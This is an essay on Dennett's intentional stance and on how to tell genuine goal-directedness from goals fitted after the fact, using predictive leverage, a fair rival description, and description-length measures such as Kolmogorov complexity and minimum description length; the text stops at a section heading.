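# Predictive leverage, the intentional stance and goals attributed after the fact

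## Goals fitted after the fact, and Dennett's three stances

The intentional stance is a way of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent. The observer attributes beliefs and desires to it, and expects it to do whatever would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) named the method. He also held that having beliefs and desires is just being predictable in this way. His view therefore depends heavily on what counts as a successful prediction, because almost any behavior can look like the pursuit of a goal to someone who already knows the outcome.

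Dennett (1981) raised this problem in *True Believers*, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and desires above all else to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, which is what the lectern does and will do again tomorrow. Dennett conceded that if correct predictions of this kind make a thing a believer, then anything is one.

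An observer can fit a goal to any physical process by waiting until it ends and calling its final state the goal. By this method, a dropped cup had the goal of breaking into exactly the shards it left. The process always achieves its goal, because the observer copied the goal from the result. But then every process optimizes something, and saying that something has a goal no longer distinguishes a dog from a puddle.

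### Targets, optimizers and utility functions

A *target* is the state or outcome that a system is supposedly aiming at. For a woman hurrying to the station, it might be a seat on the 8.10 train. A *post-hoc target* is one that an observer chooses to fit behaviour that is already known. For example, a walker who loses the path and comes out beside a pond can tell her friends that she was heading for the pond. She may be right, but her arrival there cannot be used to test the claim.

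A *gerrymandered target* is a post-hoc target that lists the details of what happened and has no simpler description. (The word comes from electoral districts whose boundaries politicians draw around the voters they want.) After a windy night, someone could claim that the wind was trying to put this leaf by the gate, that one on the step, and so on for every leaf on the lawn. Describing this target requires listing where each leaf landed, whereas a target like "the pond" takes two words.

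An *optimizer* is a system that tends to bring about its target from many starting points and despite disturbances. In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint gives the example of his dog, who still finds his water bowl on waking if Flint picks him up asleep and moves him a few inches. By contrast, moving one billiard ball a few inches while the others are bouncing around the table will probably leave the balls in a very different final arrangement. This definition has more content than the dropped cup's "aim" because it covers starting points other than the actual one. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the objector can choose a different target that the billiard table does meet, such as the balls coming to rest, which happens from almost any start.

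A *utility function* is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the system supposedly prefers. A commuter's utility function might assign 10 to getting home by six, 6 to getting home by seven and 0 to spending the night in the office. On the standard model, a rational chooser takes the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

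The objection is strongest here, because the definition doesn't limit which outcomes can be assigned high utility. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes the utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to all others. He was replying to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who gave the example of a robot that only twitches. Whatever the twitches cause, some utility function ranks that outcome above all others, and the robot maximizes it perfectly.

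McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They represent a system by its *policy*, a complete account of what it would do, or with what probability, given any series of inputs. They represent an attribution of beliefs and a goal by an imagined environment in which an event called success may or may not occur. The attribution is permissible if the system's policy makes success at some point as probable as any policy could. Every system has at least one permissible attribution, because one can imagine an environment in which success is equally likely whatever the system does, and every policy is optimal there.

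An obvious repair is to accept only attributions that pick out the system's actual policy as the single best one, but this would exclude a mouse that occasionally turns at random and admit the lectern. McGregor and his co-authors show that a goal description can single out a policy if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it involves no chance.

Few people who meet the objection conclude that lecterns have goals. Dovetail, a research group looking for a formal definition of optimization, lists "trivial optimization targets" among the hard cases in *Defining optimization*. It doubts that they are a serious challenge, though it expects a good definition to clear them up. We still need to explain what is wrong with such targets, and Dennett's answer depends on comparing different ways of predicting the same thing.

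### Three ways to predict an alarm clock, or a person

Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a system will do from its physical make-up and the laws of nature. To predict when an alarm clock will ring, they would open the case, find out what drives it, measure the parts and calculate when the hammer will hit the bell. This is laborious, but Dennett thought it could in principle be used on anything, and it is often practical. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner.

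From the *design stance*, one predicts that a system will do what it is designed to do. Most people expect an alarm clock to ring at the time it is set for, without knowing or caring whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips inside. The physical stance and the design stance can give the same prediction. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, gives the example of a clockwork clock that will show five o'clock in fifteen minutes. One can predict this by applying physics to the clock's parts or by knowing what a clock is for. The design stance takes far less work, but it relies on the clock being in working order. If the clock is pumped full of liquid helium, to take Dennett's example, its design is no longer any guide and one has to go back to the physics.

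The intentional stance drops the details of the design as well. Dennett sets it out as a procedure:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

Dennett's example is one side of a telephone call. Mrs Gardner answers the phone in her kitchen, greets the caller as "dear", and asks whether he is coming home early, within the hour, and bringing the boss to dinner. She then tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and to drive carefully. Without knowing anything about the route, the traffic or the shop, anyone who overhears her can predict that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Predicting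 the same event from physics would require that information and far more, and Dennett imagined Martians with superhuman powers of calculation doing it.

The three stances don't contradict one another, and nobody has to choose one for good. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which introduced the scheme, uses the example of a chess computer. The computer's opponent does best to take the intentional stance and ask what the most rational move would be, while the person redesigning the program takes the design stance and the repairman takes the physical stance.

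### Which beliefs, which desires

The observer has to attribute the beliefs and desires the system ought to have, because the procedure would be worthless if he could choose any he liked. For beliefs, the working rule in *True Believers* is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience so far has made available to it. Someone who watched another person load a gun believes that it is loaded, and we want a very good explanation before we accept that he didn't know. False beliefs always need such an explanation. A man may believe that there is a snake on the next barstool, but only because he seems to see one there and is right about where he is sitting.

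The rule for attributing desires is to start with the basic ones: survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The observer then adds desires for whatever the system believes is a good means to these. Bizarre or self-destructive desires need a special explanation, as false beliefs do. Highly specific desires are hard to attribute without language. Dennett's example is an order for a two-egg mushroom omelette with French bread and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. It is hard to see what could justify attributing exactly that desire to someone before they asked for it. The observer also starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and lowers that estimate as failures appear.

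Dennett acknowledged in 1971 that this reasoning is circular, because what a creature's behaviour reveals about its desires depends on what it believes, and what it reveals about its beliefs depends on what it desires. He thought an observer could start from a few things outside the circle: the creature's demonstrable needs, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. Faced with unknown animals on a distant planet, he would first find out what endangers and sustains them, then estimate which goals would serve them best, and only then begin to predict their behaviour. Starting from needs lets an observer infer a goal without first looking at the behaviour that the goal is supposed to predict.

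With these rules in place, Dennett could define an *intentional system* as one whose behaviour is reliably and "voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance. He illustrated this kind of definition with astrology. If astrology worked on some people, we could call them astrological systems and would want to know why it worked on them, though as far as anyone knows there are no such people.

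Dennett's view of the observer's role changed. In 1971 he held that a thing was an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. By 1981 he was discouraging the reading on which a machine might be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one. He wrote that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work is a perfectly objective matter. Whether it is objective is still disputed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, and that a score for it only indicates how well a formal model fits the system. Dennett could accept that such scores measure fit, but he would add that the observer does not decide how good the fit is. That is plausible, provided that everyone agrees on what the model should be compared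 with and which behaviour it has to fit.

### What is wrong with the lectern

Read literally, Dennett's definition does not exclude the lectern, because the lectern's behaviour is reliably predictable from the belief and desire he gave it. The word "extensively" helps a little to exclude it, since there is only ever one prediction to make. Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example of a stone that craves cheese. If the stone takes a mouse's place in a maze, its best effort to reach the cheese looks the same as doing nothing, because it cannot move. A system with only one possible behaviour fits any goal for which that behaviour is the best it can do.

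Dennett replies that we have no reason to use the intentional strategy on the lectern, because it gives us no predictive power that we did not have before. We already knew that the lectern would do nothing, and we "tailored the beliefs and desires to fit in a quite unprincipled way". The attribution is literally unprincipled, because it breaks both of his rules. The lectern has had no experience from which it could have learned where the centre of the civilized world is, and it has no need that being there would meet. He adds that the intentional strategy is often the only practical one for people, animals and computers.

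Dennett makes two objections without separating them, because the lectern is open to both. The first is that the attribution must beat a rival description that predicts the same behaviour from physics or mechanism, without goals. The second is that the observer must fix the attribution before seeing the evidence that tests it. Later writers sometimes keep only the first. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, Dennett's answer is that the intentional stance must be required for predicting the system, and the lectern fails because the physical stance predicts it just as well. That is a fair account of the first objection, but it omits the second. Fernandez keeps both. He wants the goal model to be a more efficient predictor than the mechanical one, and he also complains that the twitching robot's utility function, which is fitted to its behaviour, can't be used to predict what the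 robot will do. He compares it to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

Each complaint can apply without the other. The desire in "a falling stone wants to reach the ground" isn't fitted after the fact, because we can attribute it to the next stone before dropping it, and that stone will fall as predicted. But Orseau, McGill and Legg object in *Agents and Devices* (2018) that the desire doesn't explain why a stone in flight follows a parabola rather than some other path, while Newtonian physics gives the trajectory directly.

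In Dennett's 1971 paper, a mouse sees a cat waiting at a mousehole on the left and cheese on the right, and Dennett predicts from what mice need that it will go right. Now imagine an observer who knows nothing about mice and only starts to theorize after the mouse has gone right. "It wanted the cheese" is far shorter than any physiological explanation of the same movement, but so are "it wanted to get away from the cat" and "it wanted to go right". All three fit because the observer made them up to fit. To find out whether any of them is useful, he would need to move the cat and the cheese and predict where the mouse will go before it moves.

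## What a goal must out-predict

Suppose the observer moves the cat and the cheese, predicts that the mouse will now go left, and is right. This is better than making up a story afterwards, but it doesn't show that he needed to attribute a goal to the mouse. Perhaps the mouse simply alternates between left and right. A neighbour who had noticed only that habit would have made the same prediction.

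*Predictive leverage* is how much better a description predicts than its rivals do. Dennett (1991) used the phrase in *Real Patterns* to describe folk psychology, the everyday practice of interpreting one another as people who believe and want things. He wrote that without folk psychology's predictive power, we would be "baffling ciphers" to each other. He did not define predictive leverage, and a description can predict better than a rival in several ways.

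A goal description can be more accurate, so that its predictions come true more often or are more exact. It can be more economical, so that the predictor needs less information or calculation. In Dennett's example, if someone throws a brick at a man, we can easily predict that he will duck, but not if we have to trace the photons from the brick to his eyeball and the neurotransmitters from his optic nerve to his motor nerves. The description can also have more scope, so that one generalization covers many cases with little in common physically. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) gives the prediction "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which holds whether the animal runs, digs or swims.

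A method of prediction can be accurate, easy to use or widely applicable without being all three. A tide table is accurate and quick to read, but it is no use in the next harbour. Predicting that tomorrow will be like today is easy in any climate, but the prediction is often wrong.

### The chess computer

An opponent who wants to know the next move of Dennett's 1971 chess computer could take any of the three stances.

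To predict the machine's reply from the physical stance, the opponent would need to know the state of every relevant component and trace the energy of his input through the machine until it typed its reply on paper. Dennett called this a pointless and herculean labour that would work in principle, unless the machine contained a device that amplified quantum chance, such as a radium "randomizer". In practice, the physical stance is useful for predicting breakdowns, such as that nothing will happen when someone types because the machine isn't plugged in or is full of flood water.

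To predict the machine's reply from the design stance, the opponent needs its program. He can follow the instructions for the move he has in mind and predict the exact reply, which will be correct as long as the machine doesn't break down. He can do this at several levels of detail, treating the machine as a collection of transistors and switches, of multipliers and dividers, or of larger parts that generate strategies and test their consequences. But Dennett thought the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

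The intentional stance requires a different kind of knowledge. The opponent needs to know the machine's goals and their relative weights (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), the rules, the position on the board, and the information the machine has, including misinformation. The machine's information might include the fact that he can't see four moves ahead, or that he has a weakness for exchanging knights and bishops. He then works out the most rational move for a player with those goals and that information.

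Dennett acknowledged that predicting a machine's moves from the intentional stance is precarious. The opponent may not know the machine's goals and information, or these may not single out one best move. He may be a worse player than the machine and miss the move it finds. The program may also have a flaw that makes it blunder where a rational player would not, and the intentional stance would give him no warning of it.

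Someone predicting a chess move from the intentional stance usually ends up with a shortlist. In 1981 Dennett wrote that a typical position has very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. Ten years later he described this as a limitation, writing that the intentional stance can usually eliminate "only ninety percent" of the legal moves.

That is still a large gain. Take a position with forty legal moves. Someone who knows only the rules has one chance in forty of guessing the reply. If the machine's goals narrow the field to six equally likely moves, the chance is one in six, and if they eliminate ninety per cent it is one in four. The gain also multiplies over a series of moves. If every position offers forty replies, three replies in a row can come in 64,000 combinations, but with six live options each time there are only 216. (All this assumes that the machine's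 actual move is on the shortlist.)

Predictions about people are often just as loose. Dennett conceded that nobody can predict a stock trader's exact purchases or a politician's exact words from their beliefs and desires, but one can be very confident that a particular trader won't buy utilities today. He thought this looseness was a strength, because a prediction that ignores details can be the starting point for another. Suppose the US Secretary of State announced that he was a paid KGB agent. Although nothing like it has ever happened, we could predict that the President would confer with the Cabinet and that the Secretary would be relieved of his duties pending investigations. Reporters would hear this at a news conference and write stories, editors would comment on the stories, and readers would write letters to the editors. Dennett argued that no practical extension of physics or biology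 could predict that chain of events.

So far the chess player has out-predicted only someone who knows nothing but the rules. An opponent with a second copy of the computer could do much better by playing his intended move on the copy and reading off the reply. If the program involves no chance, the prediction would be exact and would take him almost no effort, so he would not need the machine's goals to predict that game. But he would learn nothing from the copy about how a different program would reply, whereas "it will try not to lose its queen for nothing" is a good prediction about nearly every chess program and human player.

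### Nozick's Martians

Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, had raised a much more general form of this difficulty. He imagined Martians so intelligent that we are to them as simple thermostats are to clever engineers. They see Wall Street as a mass of subatomic particles, and they can calculate days in advance which ink marks will appear on the tape as the closing Dow Jones average. They can predict our every movement without treating any of us as having beliefs or desires. From their point of view, we would not be believers at all, and whether we had goals would depend on who was watching.

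Dennett could not shrug this off, because he had dismissed the lectern for the same lack of new predictive power.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords. But he could have dialled and spoken in indefinitely many other ways, or another person could have placed the order, and the market would have done the same thing next. Martians who don't see this "have failed to see a real pattern". He compared them to someone who knows all about one spark plug but doesn't realize that other devices would fit the same socket and run the engine equally well.

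Dennett then imagined one of the Martians in a predicting contest with an Earthling. Both observe Mrs Gardner's telephone call, and both correctly predict that a car will arrive at her house with two people and a bottle. The Martian has had to calculate, among much else, that the car will slow down at an intersection five miles from the house and so avoid another vehicle, whose course he has also had to compute. The Earthling knows none of this. Dennett thought this would look like magic to the Martian, who could not see how the Earthling knew that the person who got out of the car to buy the bottle would get back in.

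Dennett saw a flaw in this story. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so he already regards the Earthling as having beliefs and wanting to win, and it is odd that he can't see the same pattern in Mrs Gardner. To get around this, Dennett suggested that the Earthling might learn Martian and disguise himself as a Martian. He also argued that any being that observes, theorizes and communicates must take the intentional stance at least towards itself. The Martians would therefore have the concepts of belief and desire, though Dennett accepted that they might still fail to apply them to us.

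An audience member at Oxford raised another objection. If the Martian included the Earthling in his physical calculations, he would compute the Earthling's prediction in advance and not be surprised by it. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that the Earthling, a physical system cut off from nearly all the events the Martian had needed to know about, could produce a true sentence about the car.

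### What survives an unlimited predictor

The gain in accuracy disappears because the Martians are right about everything, including the broker who misreads his notes and the husband who skids into a ditch and never arrives.

The Earthling's prediction takes less effort than the Martian's, and a third party could measure the difference. The Earthling used one side of a short telephone call, while the Martian used the state of every object that might affect the journey. Much of the force of Dennett's contest comes from this difference, but the saving is worth nothing to Nozick's Martians, who calculate without effort. Taken on its own, the contest needn't baffle the Martian for long, since he can trace both the voice on the telephone and the movements of the car back to the same brain. He would have a harder time explaining the scope of the Earthling's success, which extends to other callers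 who travel by train or on foot and bring flowers or bad news.

The argument from scope holds up best. A Martian might answer Dennett by calculating what would have happened if the broker had dialled with his thumb, had a cold, or sent his assistant. He would get a very long list of movements that have the same effect on the market. If someone then asked him what else belongs on the list, he could go on calculating cases one at a time forever, but he would miss the pattern unless he noticed that they are all ways of ordering 500 shares. Dennett was right that the pattern is there whether or not the Martian notices it.

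But a Martian who misses the pattern still predicts every physical event correctly. According to *Dennett y el realismo fisicista*, an article in the Spanish journal *Daímon*, Dennett claimed that certain predictions are available only from the higher stances, so anyone who doesn't adopt those stances fails to notice something real. This can be true only of predictions in general terms, such as that someone will place an order by one means or another, because the Martian has already predicted the exact movements that will make them true.

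The stockbroker example also shows less about goals than Dennett needed. Understanding what spark plugs have in common takes only the design stance, since spark plugs have no desires, and a device that placed the order on a timer would affect the market just as the broker did. So the example shows that a purely physical account leaves out real patterns, but not that they are patterns of belief and desire. Dennett added that society also has "pivot points", where what people do depends on what they believe or desire and not on any other way in which they are alike or different. He needed this claim but gave no example of it in that passage.

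*Real Patterns* gives an example of predicting behaviour from beliefs and desires. Dennett expects a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign in its window to draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. He also expects changes to the sign's colour or lettering to matter less than changes to its meaning. He reported no trial, but anyone could run one by varying the sign. The people who come in all read English and would like a free lunch, and it would be hard to state what they share in terms of retinas and leg muscles.

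The predictive gain from attributing a goal is still relative to the observer. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), pointed out that what people know about a thermostat is often easiest to express in terms of what it believes and wants, even though repairmen combine the design and physical stances. The householder gains something from talk of goals that a repairman looking at the same thermostat doesn't. Whether one description does better than another at a given task is an objective matter, as Dennett said, but the size of the gain depends on which other descriptions the observer has available and what they want to predict. Whether the thermostat has a goal presumably doesn't depend on who is observing it. So having a goal can't consist in giving a particular observer leverage. At most, that leverage is evidence of a pattern that would be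 there for any observer.

### Why the physical prediction wins

Dennett also ranks the stances in a footnote to *Real Patterns*. Physical predictions "trump" design predictions, which trump intentional ones, but the stronger predictions come with "a loss of portability and a (usually unbearable) computational cost".

The order follows from what someone using each stance assumes. Someone predicting from the design stance assumes that nothing has broken, and someone predicting from the intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. If a fuse has blown in the chess computer, the person who has checked the fuse knows that no move is coming, while the others still expect one. If the program has a bug, someone who has followed the instructions can foresee a blunder that a player reasoning about the best move can't. The same can happen with people. Dennett's 1971 example is an obsessively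 "countersuggestive" asylum patient. An attendant who knows that the patient always does the opposite of what people suggest can predict him better from that fact about how he works than by asking what it would be sensible for him to do.

McCarthy noticed that a malfunction doesn't always force us to use physics to predict what will happen. Someone who sees that an alarm clock is running slow can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or transistors. A person's mistakes are often predictable from a false belief. So failures only sometimes reverse predictions made from a higher stance, and a small correction is often enough.

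The ranking also applies only to predictions that someone has worked out. If a Martian predicts that the husband's car will crash, we should believe the Martian over Mrs Gardner. But a human physicist in her kitchen has no physical prediction about the car to compare with hers.

Dennett did not explain what he meant by portability, but a natural reading is scope. A complete physical account of one computer doesn't carry over to a computer with different circuits, even if it runs the same program. Knowledge of the program carries over to any machine that runs it, but not to a different program. Knowledge that the player is trying to win carries over to different circuits and different programs.

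Dennett was replying here to the philosopher Paul Churchland, who expected neuroscience to find a pattern so superior that we would stop talking about beliefs and desires, except perhaps in everyday life. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently detailed account of the brain would predict some of what folk psychology has to treat as noise. But he denied that more accuracy is always worth having, since scientists constantly give it up for convenience. For most purposes engineers use Newton's mechanics rather than Einstein's, and economists treat buyers and sellers as perfectly rational and perfectly informed. How much error is tolerable depends on how dangerous mistakes are and how much effort the predictor can put in. Describing something in terms of a goal can therefore be less accurate than describing its physics and still be better for the purpose at hand.

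### Choosing a fair rival

An informative test of a goal compares it with the best account that leaves out goals and takes about as much effort to use. Complete physics is a poor rival because it always predicts more accurately than a goal does, so a test of accuracy would imply that nobody has ever wanted anything. A goal is always easier to use than complete physics, but so is almost any rough summary, including the idea that a falling stone wants to reach the ground. Neither comparison can distinguish something that has goals, such as a dog, from something that doesn't, such as a puddle.

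Bennett asks why we shouldn't always prefer a chemical explanation of an animal's behaviour to one that cites its goals, given that chemical principles go deeper and can be more precise. He answers that goals are legitimate when they group together episodes that no single mechanical account covers, which he calls the *unity condition*. Another answer is that we often don't know the chemistry, but this makes talk of goals a stopgap. A third is that we are free to describe things as we like, but this lets us attribute goals even to a thermostat. Bennett thought Dennett too often sounded as if he held this third view.

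Bennett illustrates the condition with a sea creature. Suppose that whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, it waves its tentacles and brings them towards its mouth. One rule linking a kind of stimulus to a kind of movement covers everything it does, and saying that it wants food adds nothing. Now suppose that the creature gets food in many ways, in response to many different signals. Its surroundings have in common only that they offer some way of getting food, and its movements have in common only that they get it. We can't describe what the creature does without mentioning food, which entitles us to say that it is after food. To allow for mistakes, Bennett requires only that the surroundings resemble ones in which that movement would have brought food.

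Bennett's condition requires the gain in scope and specifies the rival explanation. It excludes the thermostat, which closes its switch whenever the temperature falls below the setting. Bennett also concedes that a chemical explanation of any one episode may be better than one in terms of goals, so the two must be compared over a whole range of episodes.

The rival must be a simple rule linking stimulus to movement, not just any mechanism. Suppose that a physiologist found one circuit in the brain that was active whenever an animal looked for food, whatever method it used. Most people would say that the physiologist had found out how the animal's wanting works, not that it had never wanted food. If any mechanism could count as the rival, we would have to deny goals to one animal after another as biology advanced. Dennett seems to have agreed. In a passage that Bennett quotes, Dennett says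 that what disconfirms an account in terms of beliefs and desires is "a much too simple mechanical explanation".

The design stance needs particular care as a rival because it may already contain a goal. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two ways of spelling it out for technical artefacts, one of which presupposes taking the intentional stance towards a designer. "This thermostat is designed to keep the room at 20 degrees" is then partly a statement about what somebody wanted. If the rival starts from that sentence, it already includes the target, and the claim that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees can't predict anything more. For a fair comparison, the rival should describe only the mechanism, such as a metal strip that bends as it cools and closes a contact.

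The rival should also have the same information as the goal attribution, and a chance to use it. Mrs Gardner's neighbour may know that her husband's car pulls in at seven every evening. He can predict the car's arrival from this habit alone, so its arrival is weak evidence that anyone was acting on a wish. But he can't predict from the habit that the car will come early tonight, that the boss will be in it, or that there will be a bottle of wine. The overheard conversation and the assumption that people try to do what they have agreed to do deserve some credit for those predictions.

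Finally, the goal and the rival explanation have to predict the same thing at the same level of detail. If the question is which of the animal's muscles will contract first, "it will go after that rabbit somehow" doesn't help, and physiology predicts better. If the question is whether the animal will end up on the far side of a stream when the rabbit crosses it, the goal is enough to predict that it will, while a physiologist would need to know the stream, the bank and every step on the way. The choice of question can therefore often determine which explanation wins, and the choice of baseline in any formal measure of goal-directedness raises the same problem. Whoever runs the comparison should settle the question before seeing the behaviour, for the same reason that the observer should settle the goal beforehand.

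## Real patterns and the cost of describing a goal

To compare a goal with a rival description, an observer needs a way to measure both. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett measured descriptions by their length. He asked whether any description could convey the same data in less space than a complete listing. He wanted to defend the reality of beliefs, but he began with a much simpler case, six rectangles of printed dots.

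### Six frames of dots

Each rectangle, or frame, has ten rows of ninety dots. The same program printed all six frames. Along each row it printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so a perfect frame would show five black squares, a pattern Dennett called bar code. The program also added random errors, and Dennett varied how many. In frame D the squares are almost perfect. Frames A and C have 25% noise. Frame F has so many errors that nobody could tell it from a random scatter.

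Dennett thought that a pattern is something one could in principle recognize, so an "indiscernible pattern" is close to a contradiction. This counts against saying that the pattern is in F too just because the same program produced it. To make the idea precise, he asked how many bits (yes-or-no answers) it would take to send a frame to someone who can't see it.

The sender can describe any frame by giving the color of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. For frame D, the sender can use a shorter description, "ten rows of ninety, ten black followed by ten white, with the following exceptions", and then list the wrong dots. If there are nine wrong dots and each position takes ten bits to state, the list takes 90 bits.

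With more noise, giving the position of each exception soon takes as many bits as the listing, because ninety exceptions already take 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, there are 225 exceptions, and their positions would take 2,250 bits. But the sender and the receiver can agree on a numbering of all the ways to place 225 errors among 900 dots, and then the sender only has to send one number, which takes about 725 bits, so the description is still shorter than the listing. If half the dots are wrong, the number takes about 895 bits, and the sender needs another ten to state how many errors there are, so the total is more than 900. This is why Dennett said that F's description would tend to be slightly longer than the listing.

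He concluded that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the verbatim listing, even if nobody can find that description. The philosopher Tyler Millhouse ran a similar test with checkerboards, which Geometry Matters' *Are patterns real or imagined?* reproduces. Six images with increasing noise each took up 65 kilobytes, and a compression program reduced them to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 kilobytes. On this view, data can contain more or less of a pattern.

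Under Dennett's criterion, a pattern can exist even if nobody is able to see it. If frame B were written in hexadecimal, with each digit standing for four dots, a reader who would spot the squares at once in print would see only a jumble. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the same pieces are placed at random, while novices find both boards equally hard. The experts have learned to see patterns in the real position that novices miss.

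### Why "F" is not a short description

Sending only a frame's name seems to take far fewer bits, since the letter "F" needs only a few. Dennett addressed this in the twelfth footnote of his paper, and his answer explains what is wrong with a gerrymandered target.

The letter works only if the receiver already has the six frames. A general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots. There are 2<sup>900</sup> of these, so telling them all apart takes names of up to 900 bits, as long as the listing. A code can give a few frames short names, but in any code fewer than one frame in a thousand can have a name of under 890 bits.

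The claim that the wind was trying to put the leaves exactly where they fell sounds short because the listener can look at the lawn. Someone who has never seen the lawn would need the full list of positions, and that list already contains everything the wind's "goal" was meant to explain. The utility function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of a robot's twitching, and 0 to all others, has the same problem. The word "actual" works like the letter "F", because specifying which consequences it refers to requires the whole history.

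"The pond" is also a name, and a walker's friends need some information to pick out that pond from all the places she might have been going. But one short name can account for every turn she took on the way there, and for the turns of another walk to the same pond. A name takes as many bits as are needed to pick out one thing from the alternatives, and it is worth including if it saves more bits elsewhere.

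### A goal on a grid, counted in bits

An invented example shows how the count works. A system moves on a 32 by 32 grid, one cell at a time, north, south, east or west. An observer records ten runs of 20 moves each. The runs begin on different sides of one particular cell, and all but 10% of the system's moves take it closer to that cell. The system is never on that cell's row or column during the runs, so two directions always take it closer and two take it further away.

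Each move is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to state. Listing all 200 moves therefore costs 400 bits. (The receiver also needs the ten starting points, but they cost the same under every description, so we can ignore them.)

The observer could instead begin by naming the cell, which takes ten bits because there are 1,024 cells. A receiver who knows the cell, and knows that the system errs one time in ten, expects each of the two right moves with a probability of 45% and each of the two wrong ones with a probability of 5%. An efficient code uses log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits for an event with probability *p*, so more likely events get shorter descriptions. A right move then takes 1.15 bits on average and a wrong one 4.32. The 180 right moves take about 207.4 bits and the 20 wrong ones about 86.4, or 294 in all. With the ten bits for the cell, the total is 304.

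| Description | Bits to state it | Bits for the moves, given it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim listing | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Target: exactly these moves | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Target: a different cell for each run | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| Rival: a drift in one diagonal direction for each run | 20 | 294 | 314 |
| Target: one cell for all ten runs | 10 | 294 | 304 |

The gerrymandered target, "exactly these moves", predicts every move perfectly, but stating it takes as much space as listing the moves, so it saves nothing. Choosing a new target cell for each run is a milder case of the same problem. Even if the ten cells fit the moves as well as the single cell did, naming them would use up nearly all of the space saved.

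The ten bits for naming the cell also account for its having been chosen afterwards. If the system had moved at random, an observer who tried all 1,024 cells would still find one that fitted best by luck. But he would have to use ten bits to name it, and luck rarely produces a fit good enough to save that many. If he fixed his code before seeing the moves, random moves would save him more than 80 bits less than once in 10<sup>23</sup> records. The single cell saves 96 bits, or around 90 once he has stated the error rate. Counting length therefore partly answers the complaint about goals fitted after the fact, even without new data.

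But a description shorter than the listing shows only that the moves weren't random. Describing the goal also has to take fewer bits than a simple rule that doesn't mention one, such as "it drifts north-east". If all ten runs had begun south-west of the cell, this rule would have predicted the moves exactly as well as the goal does. It would also have been eight bits shorter, since picking one of the four diagonal directions takes only two bits. Because the runs began on different sides, the rule has to state a new direction for each one, and the goal description is ten bits shorter. That margin is much narrower than 96 bits, though new runs from other starting points would widen it if the system really is heading for the cell.

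### The shortest description

The length of the shortest possible description of some data is called its *Kolmogorov complexity*, after the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, define it as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. They compare a record of a million tosses of a fair coin with a string that repeats "01" half a million times. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the record will output the tosses, but a program of a few words will print the repeating string. On the definition Dennett took from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, a string is random if no program much shorter than the string itself will output it. The digits from a computer's "random number generator" look like noise, but they are not random on this definition, since a short program produces them.

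Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, because no procedure will find the shortest program for every string. An observer can prove that a pattern exists by producing a short description, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is none. Likewise, someone who has tried a hundred possible goals for an animal without shortening the description of its behavior may not have thought of the right one.

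In practice people compare the candidates they have. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, sets out the usual measure, *total description length*, which is the number of bits it takes to state a model plus the number it takes to state the data given the model:

TDL(M) = L(M) + L(D|M)

The last column of the grid table is a total of this kind. The minimum description length principle is the rule of choosing the model with the lowest total.

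Gładziejewski illustrates the principle with the string 0110111001101110 and three models. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 bits and gets ten digits wrong, for a total of 12. "Repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 bits and gets two digits wrong, for a total of 10. Writing out the string takes 16. The second model has the lowest total, but only because he simplifies by counting each error as one bit. The receiver also has to know where the errors are, and specifying a position among sixteen digits takes four bits. That brings the second model to 16 bits, the same as writing out the string. In fact the string is 01101110 written twice, so a fourth model would describe it perfectly in 8 bits, but the principle can only be used to compare models that someone has already proposed.

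In an efficient code, as Gładziejewski explains, the length of a description is the negative logarithm of its probability, so the model with the shortest total description is also the most probable given the data. Using ten bits to name any of 1,024 cells gives each cell a probability of 1/1,024 before any moves are observed. By the same calculation, the target "exactly these moves" starts with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>400</sup>.

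### From cells to gliders to chess

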